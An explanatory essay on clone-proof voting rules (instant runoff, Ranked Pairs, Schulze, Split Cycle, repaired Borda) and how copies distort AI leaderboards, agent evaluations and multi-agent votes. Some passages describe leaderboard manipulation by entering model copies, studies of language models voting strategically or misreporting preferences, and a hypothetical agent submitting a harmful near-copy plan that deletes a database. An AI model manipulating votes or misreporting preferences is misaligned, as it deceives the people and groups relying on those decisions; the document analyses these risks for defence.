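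Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule with independence of clones for the Habermas Machine so that very similar statements would not split the vote. A language model writes several candidate statements from the participants' opinions, a second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the rule selects a statement from the predicted rankings. The participants then rank a set of statements themselves and criticise the winner, and the machine writes revised versions. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, identifies the rule as the Schulze method and says the designers also wanted it to resist strategic voting.

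In one session described in the explainer, all the revised statements were very similar to the previous winner. A system that rewrites its own proposals can therefore fill a ballot with near-copies without any attacker. Participants can influence the statements only through their opinions and critiques, so they have less opportunity to attack than an agent that submits its own plans. People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but this compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the Schulze rule contributed.

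One of Co-Scientist's agents calculates how similar the hypotheses are. The system does not remove similar ones, but its tournament is more likely to pair them. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a related research agent that has a language model compare hypotheses in pairs and selects the top four by Elo rating in each round. If the best hypothesis has three close variants, the four together could take every place and exclude different ideas, even if the same idea still comes first. Independence of clones would not prevent this, because it concerns a single winner.

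### Why leaderboards count like Borda

Elo ratings and leaderboard scores both come from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor i a score θᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

A leaderboard chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this implicitly produces a Borda ranking when voters have different preferences. The reason is easiest to see when every pair of competitors gets the same number of votes, s:

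1. At the best-fitting scores, each competitor's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.
2. Let F(t) be the sum, over all competitors j, of the predicted probability that a competitor with score t beats j. F increases with t.
3. Competitor i's number of wins is s × (F(θᵢ) − 1/2). The 1/2 removes the comparison of i with itself.
4. More wins therefore always mean a higher score, so the scores put the competitors in the same order as their total wins.

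If every voter compares every pair, a competitor's total wins equal its Borda total, so the attack from the ten-agent example also works on a Bradley-Terry leaderboard. With nine worse copies of B on the list, B has 91 wins and A has 90, so B gets the higher score even though A beats B in nine of their ten direct comparisons. If some pairs get more votes than others, the match with the Borda count is no longer exact.

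By the same arithmetic, a lab that enters a variant of its flagship model helps the flagship gain on a rival if users prefer the flagship to the variant more often than they prefer the rival to the variant. An exact copy is a poor choice, because the flagship wins only half its comparisons with the copy, while a rival that usually beats the flagship wins more than half of its own.

### Why identical copies can still help a lab

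Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, found another reason to enter copies. They assumed that the Bradley-Terry model describes users perfectly, which removes the Borda effect. But each copy is still scored on its own random sample of votes, so a lab that cares only about its best result gets another chance at a lucky score with every copy. If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one lab enters its model twice, its chance rises to 2/11, or 18%. If it enters the model ten times, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%.

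A copy also changes the scores of existing models, which could hurt the lab. Hays and colleagues proved that this effect is smaller than the lottery effect if there are enough models and votes and the lab's model has a real but uncertain chance of leading a ranking the lab cares about.

Their simulations treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true quality of each model. Some models rose seven or more places when a single copy was added, and the gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair. The top model at that point beat the 20th only 58% of the time, so a little luck could move a model several places. Singh and colleagues had already entered two identical copies of a model on Arena itself, and one finished several places above the other, although the margins of error overlapped.

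More votes would shrink the lottery effect, but not the Borda effect, which comes from real differences between users' preferences.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each lab ranks its own entries in advance, and no entry can score higher than one that its lab ranked above it. Suppose a lab enters two copies and ranks the first one higher. If the second copy scores higher by chance, the leaderboard lowers its score to match the first, so the pair's best score is always the first copy's. A lab can still gain slightly because the extra entry affects the other scores, but this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s. The method doesn't need to detect which models are copies.

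However, the method requires knowing which entries belong to the same lab, so a lab that registers under two names can keep its extra ticket. A lab may also have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. For example, if its best model is closed, an unlucky score for that model could pull down an open model that might have won a separate ranking of open models. The method also doesn't stop the Borda attack. In the ten-agent example, B's owner would honestly rank B above its worse copies, and B would keep its 91 wins.

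Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that real leaderboard data can be manipulated in this way. In a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes, extra entries could raise a chosen model's rank, usually by one to seven places and at most by 15. Misleading votes and a biased choice of prompts could also raise a model's rank. Even without an attack, including or leaving out one existing family of models moved other models by up to four places. Random variation explained some but not all of these shifts, which suggests that the choice of entrants affects rankings in practice.

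Fleisig and colleagues also tested a defence that, like the Dowdall system, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. With this defence, the largest gain from extra entries fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They did not try to manipulate a live leaderboard, and they expect larger leaderboards to need more manipulation. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes.

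### What happened when eight agents became sixteen

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, tested how clones affect methods for ranking AI agents. The agents were the options and 50 tasks were the voters. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received noisy scores for two agents on one task and updated its ranking. The data were artificial, so the true ranking was known.

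The experiment began with eight agents and added eight clones of randomly chosen agents. A coin flip decided whether a clone went directly above or below its original in every task's true ranking. The clones were therefore exact, although the methods received only noisy samples of their scores. Lanctot and colleagues judged each method by how well it ranked the original eight agents.

The table gives each method's average error over all rounds, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. The top-three error mostly measures how many of the true top three a method missed, with a smaller weight on their order. The full-ranking error is the share of pairs that a method put in the wrong order.

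| Method | Top three, no clones | Top three, with clones | Full ranking, no clones | Full ranking, with clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| UCB (samples promising agents more often) | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Ranked Pairs | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Nash averaging (weights tasks using game theory) | 0.124 | 0.178 | 0.088 | 0.116 |

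Simple averaging and UCB had the lowest error for the top three agents, and simple averaging also ranked the full set of eight most accurately. Ranked Pairs and Nash averaging did worse than Elo, even though they resist clones in theory and Elo does not.

This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes complete rankings. The clones also took up part of a fixed number of comparisons. Eight agents form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, so the average number of comparisons per pair fell from about 357 to 83. Simple averaging lost less information because it needs scores for each agent rather than each pair, and the number of scores per agent only halved. The experiment did not include a control with eight unrelated agents in place of the clones, which would have shown how much of the damage came from cloning itself.

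Simple averaging has a natural advantage here because an agent's average score doesn't depend on which other agents take part. But it needs scores that are comparable across tasks. On data from 57 Atari games, without clones, it had the highest top-three error of the 16 methods, at 0.242, compared with 0.028 for Ranked Pairs. The clone experiment also spread its clones at random, whereas an attacker would choose which agent to copy.

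### Would AI agents use copies to win a vote?

No published experiment appears to have let an AI agent add copied proposals to a ranked vote among other agents. The closest studies keep the options fixed and look for other kinds of manipulation.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for dishonest voting. A language model receives its preferences, four other voters' ballots and the voting rule, then casts its own ballot. The 600 elections have three to five options and use plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff or Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise victories. In half of them, the model can get a better result by voting dishonestly. A program checks every possible ballot to determine whether dishonesty can help and which ballots work best.

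The paper names no models and reports no results for language models. The only success rates it gives are baselines for simple ways of voting. In elections where a dishonest ballot can help, always voting honestly succeeds 0% of the time by definition, a random ballot 22%, and the program that checks every ballot 100%. Random ballots succeed least often under the Borda count (13%) and most often under instant runoff (30%), so the same success rate would be stronger evidence of strategic skill under Borda than under instant runoff.

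Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit that tested how easily a voter can learn to manipulate a rule, rather than chance success. The study trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively hard. This is further evidence against Lark's claim, although the networks were not language models.

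Some evidence suggests that language models can gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents reported their preferences to a mechanism that matched them with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which rewards some kinds of dishonesty, agents that misreported got better matches. Under EADA, another manipulable mechanism, misreporting often backfired. The agents had full information about preferences and the number of places available, which real agents may lack.

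*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes a test in which five AI agents rate four possible conference speakers, discuss them and rate them again. One agent has a secret connection to the weakest speaker. The test can reveal biased ratings and persuasion, but that agent cannot nominate a second, similar speaker.

An agent that misreports changes one ballot, while an agent that copies must see that extra proposals would help and then write versions that others will rank in an order that helps it win. The calculations in the previous section show which rankings let copies win, but not whether an agent with a stake in the result would think of submitting copies, or whether AI voters would rank those copies together. An experiment could test both by letting some agents submit several proposals and giving only some of those agents a stake in the result. Counting the same ballots with both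 the Borda count and a clone-independent rule would then show how many of the copiers' victories depended on the voting rule.

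## Which voting rules ignore exact copies, and why?

In the vote among ten agents, A beats B and each copy of B by 9 to 1, so any rule that elects Condorcet winners still elects A, however many copies are on the ballot. Instant runoff also elects A, because A has nine of the ten first-place votes.

A vote without a Condorcet winner is a harder test. Copeland's rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but Tideman showed that a clone can still change its result when the majorities form a cycle. Berker and colleagues give a profile of twelve voters with such a cycle, in which a₁ and a₂ are clones:

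| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a₁ > a₂ > b > c |
| 2 | a₂ > a₁ > b > c |
| 4 | b > c > a₂ > a₁ |
| 3 | c > a₂ > a₁ > b |

Without a₂, option a₁ beats b by 8 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 3, and c beats a₁ by 7 to 5. Six rules give these winners:

| Rule | Without a₂ | With a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a₁ (5 votes) | b (4 votes) |
| Borda count | a₁ and b tie (13 points) | a₂ (22 points) |
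| Instant runoff | a₁ | a₁ |
| Ranked Pairs | a₁ | a₂ |
| Schulze | a₁ | a₂ |
| Split Cycle | a₁ | a₂ |

Under plurality, the copy splits the support for a₁, and b wins. Under the Borda count, b ties with a₁ before the copy is added but finishes five points behind a₂ afterwards. The last four rules elect a version of a both times, and they do so for any set of exact clones. Delemazure showed that they can fail with near-copies.

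Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, consider independence of clones particularly important for votes over plans in AI. In their example, a robot has to cross a shallow stream. It can put on rain boots and wade, or walk to a bridge, and several algorithms rank the plans by criteria such as time or the risk of getting wet. If one planner lists "left boot first" and "right boot first" as separate plans, that should not affect the choice between wading and the bridge.

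### Instant runoff

Instant runoff is the single-winner form of the single transferable vote (STV). In each round, the option with the fewest first places drops out, and each of its ballots passes to the highest-ranked option that remains. The last option left wins. The twelve voters produce these rounds:

| Round | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | out | 4 | 3 |
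| 3 | 8 | out | 4 | out |

From the second round on, the count is the same as if a₂ had never stood. Tideman's proof, which Freeman and colleagues restate round by round, shows that this always happens:

1. Adding clones divides the first places of the original among them. Every outside option keeps the first places it had.
2. When a clone drops out, its ballots all pass to other clones, because every voter ranks the clones together.
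3. If an outside option drops out while several clones remain, it has no more first places than any single clone. It therefore has no more than the clones have together, and would have dropped out at this point without the copies too.
4. The last remaining clone holds all the ballots that a single version would have held.

The second step depends on counting only first places. Baldwin's rule also removes one option per round, but it removes the one with the lowest Borda total. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, two voters rank a > b > c, one ranks b > c > a and one ranks c > a > b. Option a wins under Baldwin's rule. After a gains a clone, b and c tie for the lowest total, and if b is removed first, c can tie with a for the win. Freeman and colleagues proved that instant runoff is the only rule of this type that ignores clones, given a few mild conditions. One is that a ranking shared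 by all voters must be a possible result.

Agents that see no difference between two copies may want to rank them equally. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) studies Approval-IRV, a version of instant runoff voting that allows such ties. Each ballot counts fully for every option tied for its top remaining place. This version also ignores clones.

### Ranked Pairs

Tideman designed Ranked Pairs to ignore clones and elect Condorcet winners. It uses margins, meaning the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x:

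1. Compare every pair of options.
2. Sort the results from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Accept each result in turn, unless it contradicts the results already accepted.
4. Elect the option at the top of the final ranking.

Without a₂, the rule accepts b > c (margin 6) and a₁ > b (margin 4). It then rejects c > a₁ (margin 2), because a₁ is already above c. Adding the copy a₂ creates three more results: a₂ > a₁ (margin 6), a₂ > b (margin 4) and c > a₂ (margin 2). The rule accepts the first two and rejects the third, so the final ranking is a₂ > a₁ > b > c.

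All clones have the same margin against any outside option, because every voter puts them on the same side of it. Tideman used this to prove that Ranked Pairs keeps clones together in its final ranking, provided that no relevant margins tie. Suppose the ranking put outside options between two clones, c above and d below, and let x be the one of these options with the largest margin against the clones, in either direction. Moving d up next to c would respect that majority if the clones beat x, and moving c down next to d would respect it if x beats the clones. The new ranking would then respect the largest majority on which the two rankings disagree, so Ranked Pairs could not have produced the original one.

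Majorities between clones therefore affect only the order within the block. The block's place depends on its members' results against outside options, and those margins are the same whether the block has one member or ten.

Maximin lacks this separation. In one of Tideman's examples, 27 voters rank the clones w, x and y and an outside option z. Each clone beats z by 15 to 12, but the clones form a cycle in which w beats x by 18 to 9, x beats y by 20 to 7, and y beats w by 16 to 11. Maximin elects z, even though it loses to every clone, because its worst result is 12 votes, compared with 11 for w, 9 for x and 7 for y. Ranked Pairs accepts x > y and w > x, rejects y > w, and then accepts all three wins over z, so w wins despite the cycle.

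### Schulze and Split Cycle

The Schulze method compares options using chains of majority wins. A path from x to y is a chain in which x beats some option, that option beats the next, and so on until one beats y. The strength of a path is its smallest margin of victory. An option x wins if, for every other option y, the strongest path from x to y is at least as strong as the strongest path from y to x.

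In the twelve-voter profile, a₂ has a path of strength 6 to a₁ and paths of strength 4 to b and c. Every path back to a₂ ends with c's win over a₂, by a margin of 2, so a₂ wins. Without a₂, a₁ wins because its paths to b and c have strength 4, while their paths back to a₁ have strength 2.

Extra clones can't create a stronger path between a clone and an outside option, or between two outside options. Suppose a path enters the clone set at one clone and leaves it at another. We can replace that stretch with a single clone, because the margins for entering and leaving are the same for every clone. The shorter path has no new margins, so it is at least as strong. Extra clones therefore don't change how an outside option compares with the other options.

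*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) presents the method as a small modification of maximin and cites simulations in which the two agreed in almost 99% of cases. An updated version reports that more than 200 organisations use the method as of October 2026, including the software projects Debian and Kubernetes.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, propose a rule that is simpler to describe. It identifies the win with the smallest margin in every majority cycle, then discards all of those wins together. An option is a winner if no other option still beats it. Among the twelve voters, this removes c's wins over a₁ and a₂ and leaves a₂ unbeaten. The proof that clones don't matter applies the replacement just described to cycles. If a cycle passes through several clones and at least one outside option, those clones can be replaced with a single one without lowering the cycle's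 smallest margin.

Split Cycle elects every Schulze winner and every Ranked Pairs winner, and sometimes others, so it produces more ties. Holliday and Pacuit estimate that with very many voters it returns an average of 1.03 winners for five options, 1.16 for ten and 1.62 for thirty. These estimates come from random profiles, but they suggest that a group of agents with a long list of plans would need a good tiebreaker.

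### Ties in small groups

Ranked Pairs needs a rule for equal margins, which are common in small groups. With nine agents and complete rankings, a margin can only be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. Four options form six pairs, so at least two pairs must have the same margin. Even with 100 agents, there are only 51 possible margins, fewer than the 55 pairs that eleven options form.

The original version of Ranked Pairs tried every order of the tied results and declared a tie between all options that won under some order. Tideman could not prove that this version always ignores clones. Zavist and Tideman then found a counterexample with nine voters and seven options, a, b, b′, c, d, e and f, in which b and b′ are clones. Every comparison ends 6 to 3 or 5 to 4. Five of the 6-to-3 results form a cycle:

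a > d > e > b > f > a

Options b, b′ and c also beat d by 6 to 3, and b′ has the same results as b against e and f. Option a can win only if the rule rejects f > a.

- **With b′ on the ballot,** the rule can first accept a > d > e > b′ > f, along with b > d and c > d. This puts a above f, so it rejects f > a. It also puts b above d and b′ below e, which splits the clones. Options a, b and c are left at the top, and they form a 5-to-4 cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the rule accepts a > b and b > c first, a wins.
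- **Without b′,** the rule can reject f > a only after accepting a > d > e > b > f. This puts b below d, so only a and c can come first. Since c beats a by 5 to 4, a can't win.

Adding b′ therefore turns a into a possible winner, although a is not a clone of b. A program that processes tied pairs in a fixed order can still have this problem, because a might win under that order.

To fix this, Zavist and Tideman proposed using one voter's ballot to order the tied results. Within each tied pair, the option higher on that ballot comes first. The rule sorts the pairs by their first option, then by their second. If two options split the voters equally, the ballot decides between them. Under this order, if the comparison of d with b comes before that of e with b, then the comparison of d with b′ also comes before that of e with b′. In the counterexample, a's win required opposite orders for b and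 b′. Zavist and Tideman proved that Ranked Pairs with this tiebreaker always ignores clones.

The repair gives up anonymity because one ballot has a special role. Holliday and Pacuit report a suggestion by Tideman that restores it. The count runs once with each voter's ballot as the tiebreaker, and every option that wins at least once is a joint winner. This version still ignores clones, but a group that needs one plan must then choose among the joint winners.

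Breaking ties with an equal lottery would be a mistake. If A and B tie, each has a 50% chance, but if nine copies of B also tie, a version of B wins with probability 10/11. Independence of clones doesn't prevent this, because its two conditions cover only which options win or tie, not the lottery that follows. Tideman's solution is to draw one voter at random and elect the tied option that this voter ranks highest. Some version of B then wins with probability equal to the share of voters who prefer B to A, however many versions there are.

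The Schulze method can also produce ties in small groups. In Schulze's example, two of five voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a and one ranks c > a > b. Options a and b tie because the strongest path in each direction has a margin of 1. Schulze also breaks such ties with randomly drawn ballots, and here a and b each win half the time.

### What the clone-proof rules give up

#### Monotonicity

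A rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots, with no other changes, never makes it lose. Instant runoff fails this test, as an example with seventeen agents shows:

| Ranking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 6 | 6 |
| C > A > B | 5 | 5 |
| B > C > A | 4 | 4 |
| B > A > C | 2 | 0 |
| A > B > C (formerly B > A > C) | 0 | 2 |

Originally, C drops out first and A beats B by 11 to 6. If two agents move A from second place to first, B is left with four first places and drops out. Its ballots pass to C, which then beats A by 9 to 8. Changing the points for each place would not help. Freeman and colleagues cite a proof that no rule of this type is monotonic. Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle, however, are monotonic.

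#### Protection against other spoilers

An attacker can also add an option that is not a copy of the one it wants to defeat or elect. Holliday and Pacuit give a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with 100 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 37 | r > d > p |
| 29 | d > p > r |
| 34 | p > d > r |

Without r, instant runoff elects d by 66 to 34. With r, it eliminates d first and elects p by 63 to 37. An agent that prefers p to d could therefore gain by submitting r, even though r loses. The rules that elect Condorcet winners choose d both times.

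Ranked Pairs and Schulze have a subtler version of this weakness. Under both, adding an option can remove a winner that a majority prefers to the new option, which Split Cycle never allows. Holliday and Pacuit simulated votes with seven options and examined the profiles where Schulze returned fewer winners than Split Cycle. In more than half of these, adding some option had removed a Schulze winner that a majority preferred to that option. Schulze therefore breaks more ties than Split Cycle partly because it lets some losing options affect the result.

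Under Ranked Pairs and Schulze, adding voters who rank the winner first can make it lose. Split Cycle and instant runoff avoid this, but under instant runoff, adding voters who rank an option last can make it win.

#### Agreement between groups

Suppose a₂ is not on the ballot and the twelve voters merge with a second group of seven, in which four rank a₁ > c > b and three rank c > b > a₁. All four clone-proof rules elect a₁ in each group separately. But among the combined nineteen voters, c beats both a₁ and b by 10 to 9, so Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle elect c. Instant runoff also elects c, because it eliminates b, whose four ballots raise c from 6 to 10, while a₁ has 9.

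The Borda count can't produce this reversal. The totals from the two groups add up, so an option with the highest total in each group also has the highest combined total. This property is called consistency, and no clone-proof rule can have it without losing another basic property. Freeman and colleagues cite a theorem by John Smith and Peyton Young about rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. If such a rule is consistent, and a large enough group can always outweigh a fixed number of other voters, it must award points to options by their position in each voter's ranking. Freeman and colleagues proved that no such point system ignores clones, except the useless one that gives every position the same points.

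| Rule | Ignores exact clones | Elects Condorcet winners | Monotonic | New first-place votes never hurt | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes, with the repaired tiebreaker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borda count | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* adds that the clone-proof Condorcet rules are much more complicated than instant runoff and harder to persuade voters to accept. Such complexity matters less for software agents, although people may still want to check how a group of agents reached its decision.

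### The case for the Borda count

Defenders of the Borda count have other arguments besides consistency. Among rules that award points by position, it is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other by pairwise majority. Plurality can elect one when the majority splits its votes. The Borda count also uses every place on every ballot, whereas instant runoff uses the options below a voter's current favourite only if that favourite is eliminated.

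The Borda count also handles cycles without choosing a majority to overrule. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters’ paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, treats margins like currents in an electrical circuit and separates them into a cyclic part and a remainder. Among the twelve voters without a₂, a₁ beats b by 4, b beats c by 6, and c beats a₁ by 2. The cyclic part is the average of these margins, 4. It doesn't affect the Borda ranking, because each option gains as much from it as it loses. In the remainder, a₁ and b tie and each beats c by 2, which matches the Borda totals of 13, 13 and 10. The clone-proof Condorcet rules instead elect a₁, because they overrule the weakest majority in the cycle, c's win over a₁. If a cycle is only noise, subtracting it equally from every margin is a reasonable alternative.

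#### Accuracy when voters make mistakes

The statistical argument for the Borda count assumes that one ranking of the options is correct and that voters try to find it. Suppose every ranking is equally likely to be correct at the start, and each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of all other judgements. This is an idealisation, since independent judgements of pairs might not fit together into a ranking. After the vote, the probability that a ranking R is correct is proportional to

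e^(δ × V(R)), where δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

and V(R) is the number of pairwise judgements that agree with R.

1. If p is only slightly above 1/2, δ is close to 0 and the expression is approximately 1 + δ × V(R).
2. To find how likely x is to be the best option, add this up over all rankings that put x first.
3. Every judgement that favours x over another option agrees with all of these rankings. The number of such judgements is x's Borda total.
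4. Every judgement about a pair without x agrees with half of these rankings. The number of these judgements is the same for every x, so they favour no option.

The option with the highest Borda total is therefore the most likely to be best when voters are barely better than chance, as weak models might be on a difficult question. With more accurate voters, the Borda winner may not be the most likely to be best. As p approaches 1, the ranking that agrees with the most judgements becomes far more likely than any other, and a Condorcet winner always comes first in that ranking.

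Electing the top option of that ranking doesn't solve the problem of clones either. Tideman attributes this rule to Condorcet and applies it to the 48-voter election, in which v and w are clones of each other, as are y and z. With all five options, y wins, but v wins if w and z are removed.

Copies undermine the statistical argument because they violate its assumption that judgements are independent. An agent that prefers A to B will also prefer A to a worse copy of B, so the second judgement adds no evidence about A. In the ten-agent vote with nine copies, 90 of B's 91 points come from beating its own flawed copies, which is no evidence about A either. The argument for Borda is therefore strongest when nobody with a stake in the result can add options, as with the fixed multiple-choice answers that Zhao and colleagues used.

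## Does it matter which copy wins, and can Borda be repaired?

Independence of clones determines whether some version of a plan wins, but not which version. Suppose a₁ and a₂ in the twelve-voter profile are plans for moving a database, identical except that a₁ deletes the old database before anyone has checked the new one. Nine of the twelve agents prefer a₂, but instant runoff elects a₁.

Without a₁ on the ballot, a₂ would win. An agent that wants the old database gone can therefore succeed by submitting a₁. The harmful version, a₁, wins because a₂ has fewer first places and drops out first. The seven agents that rank b or c first all prefer a₂ to a₁, but when a₂ drops out, their ballots still count for b or c.

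### The best version in the best group

In *Composition-consistent tournament solutions and social choice functions* (1996), Laffond, Lainé and Laslier introduced a stronger property that also covers which clone wins. They seem not to have known Tideman's work, although their definition of similar options is equivalent to his definition of clones.

Composition consistency compares two ways of counting the same ballots. First, divide the options into clone sets, with any option that has no clones forming a set of its own. One count runs the rule on the full ballots. The other treats each set as a single option, finds the winning set, and then runs the same rule on the members of that set alone. The rule is composition-consistent if the two counts give the same winners for every profile and every possible division. In symbols, let D be the division, P/D the profile in which voters rank the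 sets, and P|K the ballots cut down to the members of set K. Then

f(P) = the union of f(P|K) over all sets K in f(P/D).

Any rule with this property also ignores clones, because the contest between the sets doesn't depend on how many members each set has.

Instant runoff fails the test on the twelve-voter profile. If a₁ and a₂ count as one option, their group wins, just as a₁ does when a₂ is not on the ballot. Within the group, a₂ beats a₁ 9 to 3, so the two-stage count elects a₂, but the direct count elects a₁.

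The Schulze method and Split Cycle elect a₂ here, but they fail in other cases, as Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, showed with fifteen voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | b > c > a > d |
| 5 | d > c > b > a |
| 2 | a > d > b > c |
| 2 | a > d > c > b |

Options b and c are clones, and eight voters prefer b to c while seven prefer c to b. Both rules still tie b and c. Option c beats a by a margin of 7, a beats d by 5, and d beats b by 3. This gives c a path to b of strength 3, and b's strongest path to c has the same strength. Split Cycle discards b's win over c because it has the smallest margin in the cycle b, c, a, d. Under both rules, the presence of a and d cancels the majority for b over c, and a tiebreaker might then choose c.

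#### Three versions of Ranked Pairs

Berker and colleagues found only one composition-consistent rule among the clone-proof rules they examined, the version of Ranked Pairs that uses one fixed voter's ballot to break ties between equal margins.

| How Ranked Pairs handles equal margins | Ignores clones | Composition-consistent | Treats voters alike | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elects every option that wins under some order | No | No | Yes | No (NP-hard) |
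| Uses one fixed voter's ballot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses each voter's ballot in turn and elects every winner | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

An example with two voters shows why the third version fails. One ranks x > y > z and the other ranks z > y > x. Every comparison is a tie, so x wins under the first voter's ballot and z wins under the second's. If x and y are treated as a group, the group ties with z and x ties with y inside it, so the two-stage count elects all three options. The direct count never elects y, because the only voter who ranks y above x ranks z above both.

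### How to repair a voting rule

The other rules can become composition-consistent without giving one voter a special role. Berker and colleagues describe a procedure that does this for any neutral rule by building the two-stage count into the rule.

The procedure has to decide which clone sets to use, since they can be nested or overlap. It therefore arranges them in a PQ-tree, a data structure that represents every clone set in a profile. The whole ballot is at the top, the main groups are below it, and the single options are at the bottom. The count then works downwards:

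1. Treat each group directly below the top as one option and run the rule on these groups.
2. Go to the winning group and run the rule on the smaller groups or single options inside it.
3. Repeat until a single option is left. If several groups tie, do this for each of them.

Three agents submit the rankings a > b > c > d, b > d > c > a and a > b > d > c. These rankings contain nested clone sets, so the tree first separates a from {b, c, d}, then b from {c, d}, then c from d. The ordinary Borda count elects b with 7 points, ahead of a with 6. The repaired count first compares a with the whole group {b, c, d}, and a wins by two votes to one.

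Overlapping clone sets need slightly different treatment. In the earlier example where copies of b helped c, three voters rank a > c > b > d and one ranks d > c > b > a. Both {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} are clone sets. Every ballot lists a, the pair {b, c} and d either in that order or in reverse, so the tree stores them as a chain. All comparisons along a chain have the same result, so the procedure needs to make only one. If a majority prefers one direction, the first item in that direction wins. If the two directions tie, every item in the chain advances. Here a wins by 3 to 1, however many copies of b are on the ballot.

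#### The repaired Borda count

In the ten-agent example, the tree puts A on one side and B with all its copies on the other. The repaired Borda count gives A nine points and the B group one, so A wins however many copies B has. If most agents had preferred B, the rule would have chosen the B group, then applied the count within it and elected the original, which every agent ranks above the copies.

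| Profile | Ordinary Borda count | Repaired Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, nine worse copies of B | B | A |
| 35 voters, with the copy c | b | d |
| Four voters, two extra copies of b | c | a |
| Twelve voters, with the copy a₂ | a₂ | a₂ and b tie |
| Seven agents, no clones | B | B |

The repair restores d's win in the 35-voter profile. It also restores a's tie with b among the twelve voters and selects the version of a that most of them prefer. It doesn't change the seven agents' result, even though A is the Condorcet winner, because it removes the effect of clones but not Borda's other disagreements with pairwise majorities.

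### What the repair keeps and what it costs

The repair never changes a result when the profile has no clones or the rule is already composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues proved that it also preserves anonymity and the guarantee of electing a Condorcet winner. Repaired instant runoff, for example, treats all voters alike and elects a₂ in the twelve-voter profile.

The repaired Borda count, like the ordinary one, never elects a Condorcet loser. Clones have the same results against outside options, so a Condorcet loser's group loses to every other group, and the Borda count on the groups does not elect that group.

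The procedure is fast if the original rule is fast. With n voters and m options, building the tree takes on the order of nm³ steps, or about 13,000 for ten agents and eleven plans. The rule then runs at most m times. The largest number of groups it must compare in any one run is the "decomposition degree", which *On the Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Composition-Consistent Tournament Solutions* defined for pairwise contests. If the original rule is slow, the repair can save time, because several small contests may be quicker than one large one.

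#### Ballots that break up a group

The main drawback is that one ballot can change which options count as clones. Suppose seven agents vote on plans A, B and C. Four rank A > B > C and three rank B > C > A, so B and C are clones. The table shows how the repaired Borda count responds when more agents join.

| Additional ballots | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 4 to 3 against the group {B, C} |
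| One C > A > B | B | 10 to 9 against A |
| Two A > B > C and one B > A > C | B | 14 to 13 against A |

In the second row, the new agent ranks A between B and C, so no clones are left and the ordinary Borda count decides. The agent prefers A to B but causes A to lose to B, so it would have done better to abstain. In the third row, the original seven agents and the three new ones would each elect A as separate groups, but all ten together elect B. Neither result can occur if the ordinary Borda count is used throughout.

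The repaired rule also loses monotonicity. Suppose that six agents rank A > B > C, four rank B > C > A and one ranks C > A > B. There are no clones, and B beats A by 14 points to 13. If the last agent moves B up and votes C > B > A, then B and C become clones, and A beats their group by 6 to 5, so B loses because an agent ranked it higher. The rule can also be manipulated with a single ballot. If the last agent's true ranking is C > B > A, it can vote C > A > B so that B and C are no longer clones and B wins instead of A.

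Berker and colleagues proved weaker versions of the lost guarantees, which hold as long as the clone sets stay the same. If the original rule is monotonic, ranking the winner higher still can't hurt it. If the original rule ensures that voting is never worse than abstaining, that remains true too.

#### Could another repair avoid these costs?

No repair can make Borda independent of clones and also keep its consistency between groups of voters. Öztürk (2020), in *Consistency of scoring rules*, proved that this conflict remains even if a rule that awards points by position can use further sets of points to break ties. The only composition-consistent rule of this kind declares every option a winner.

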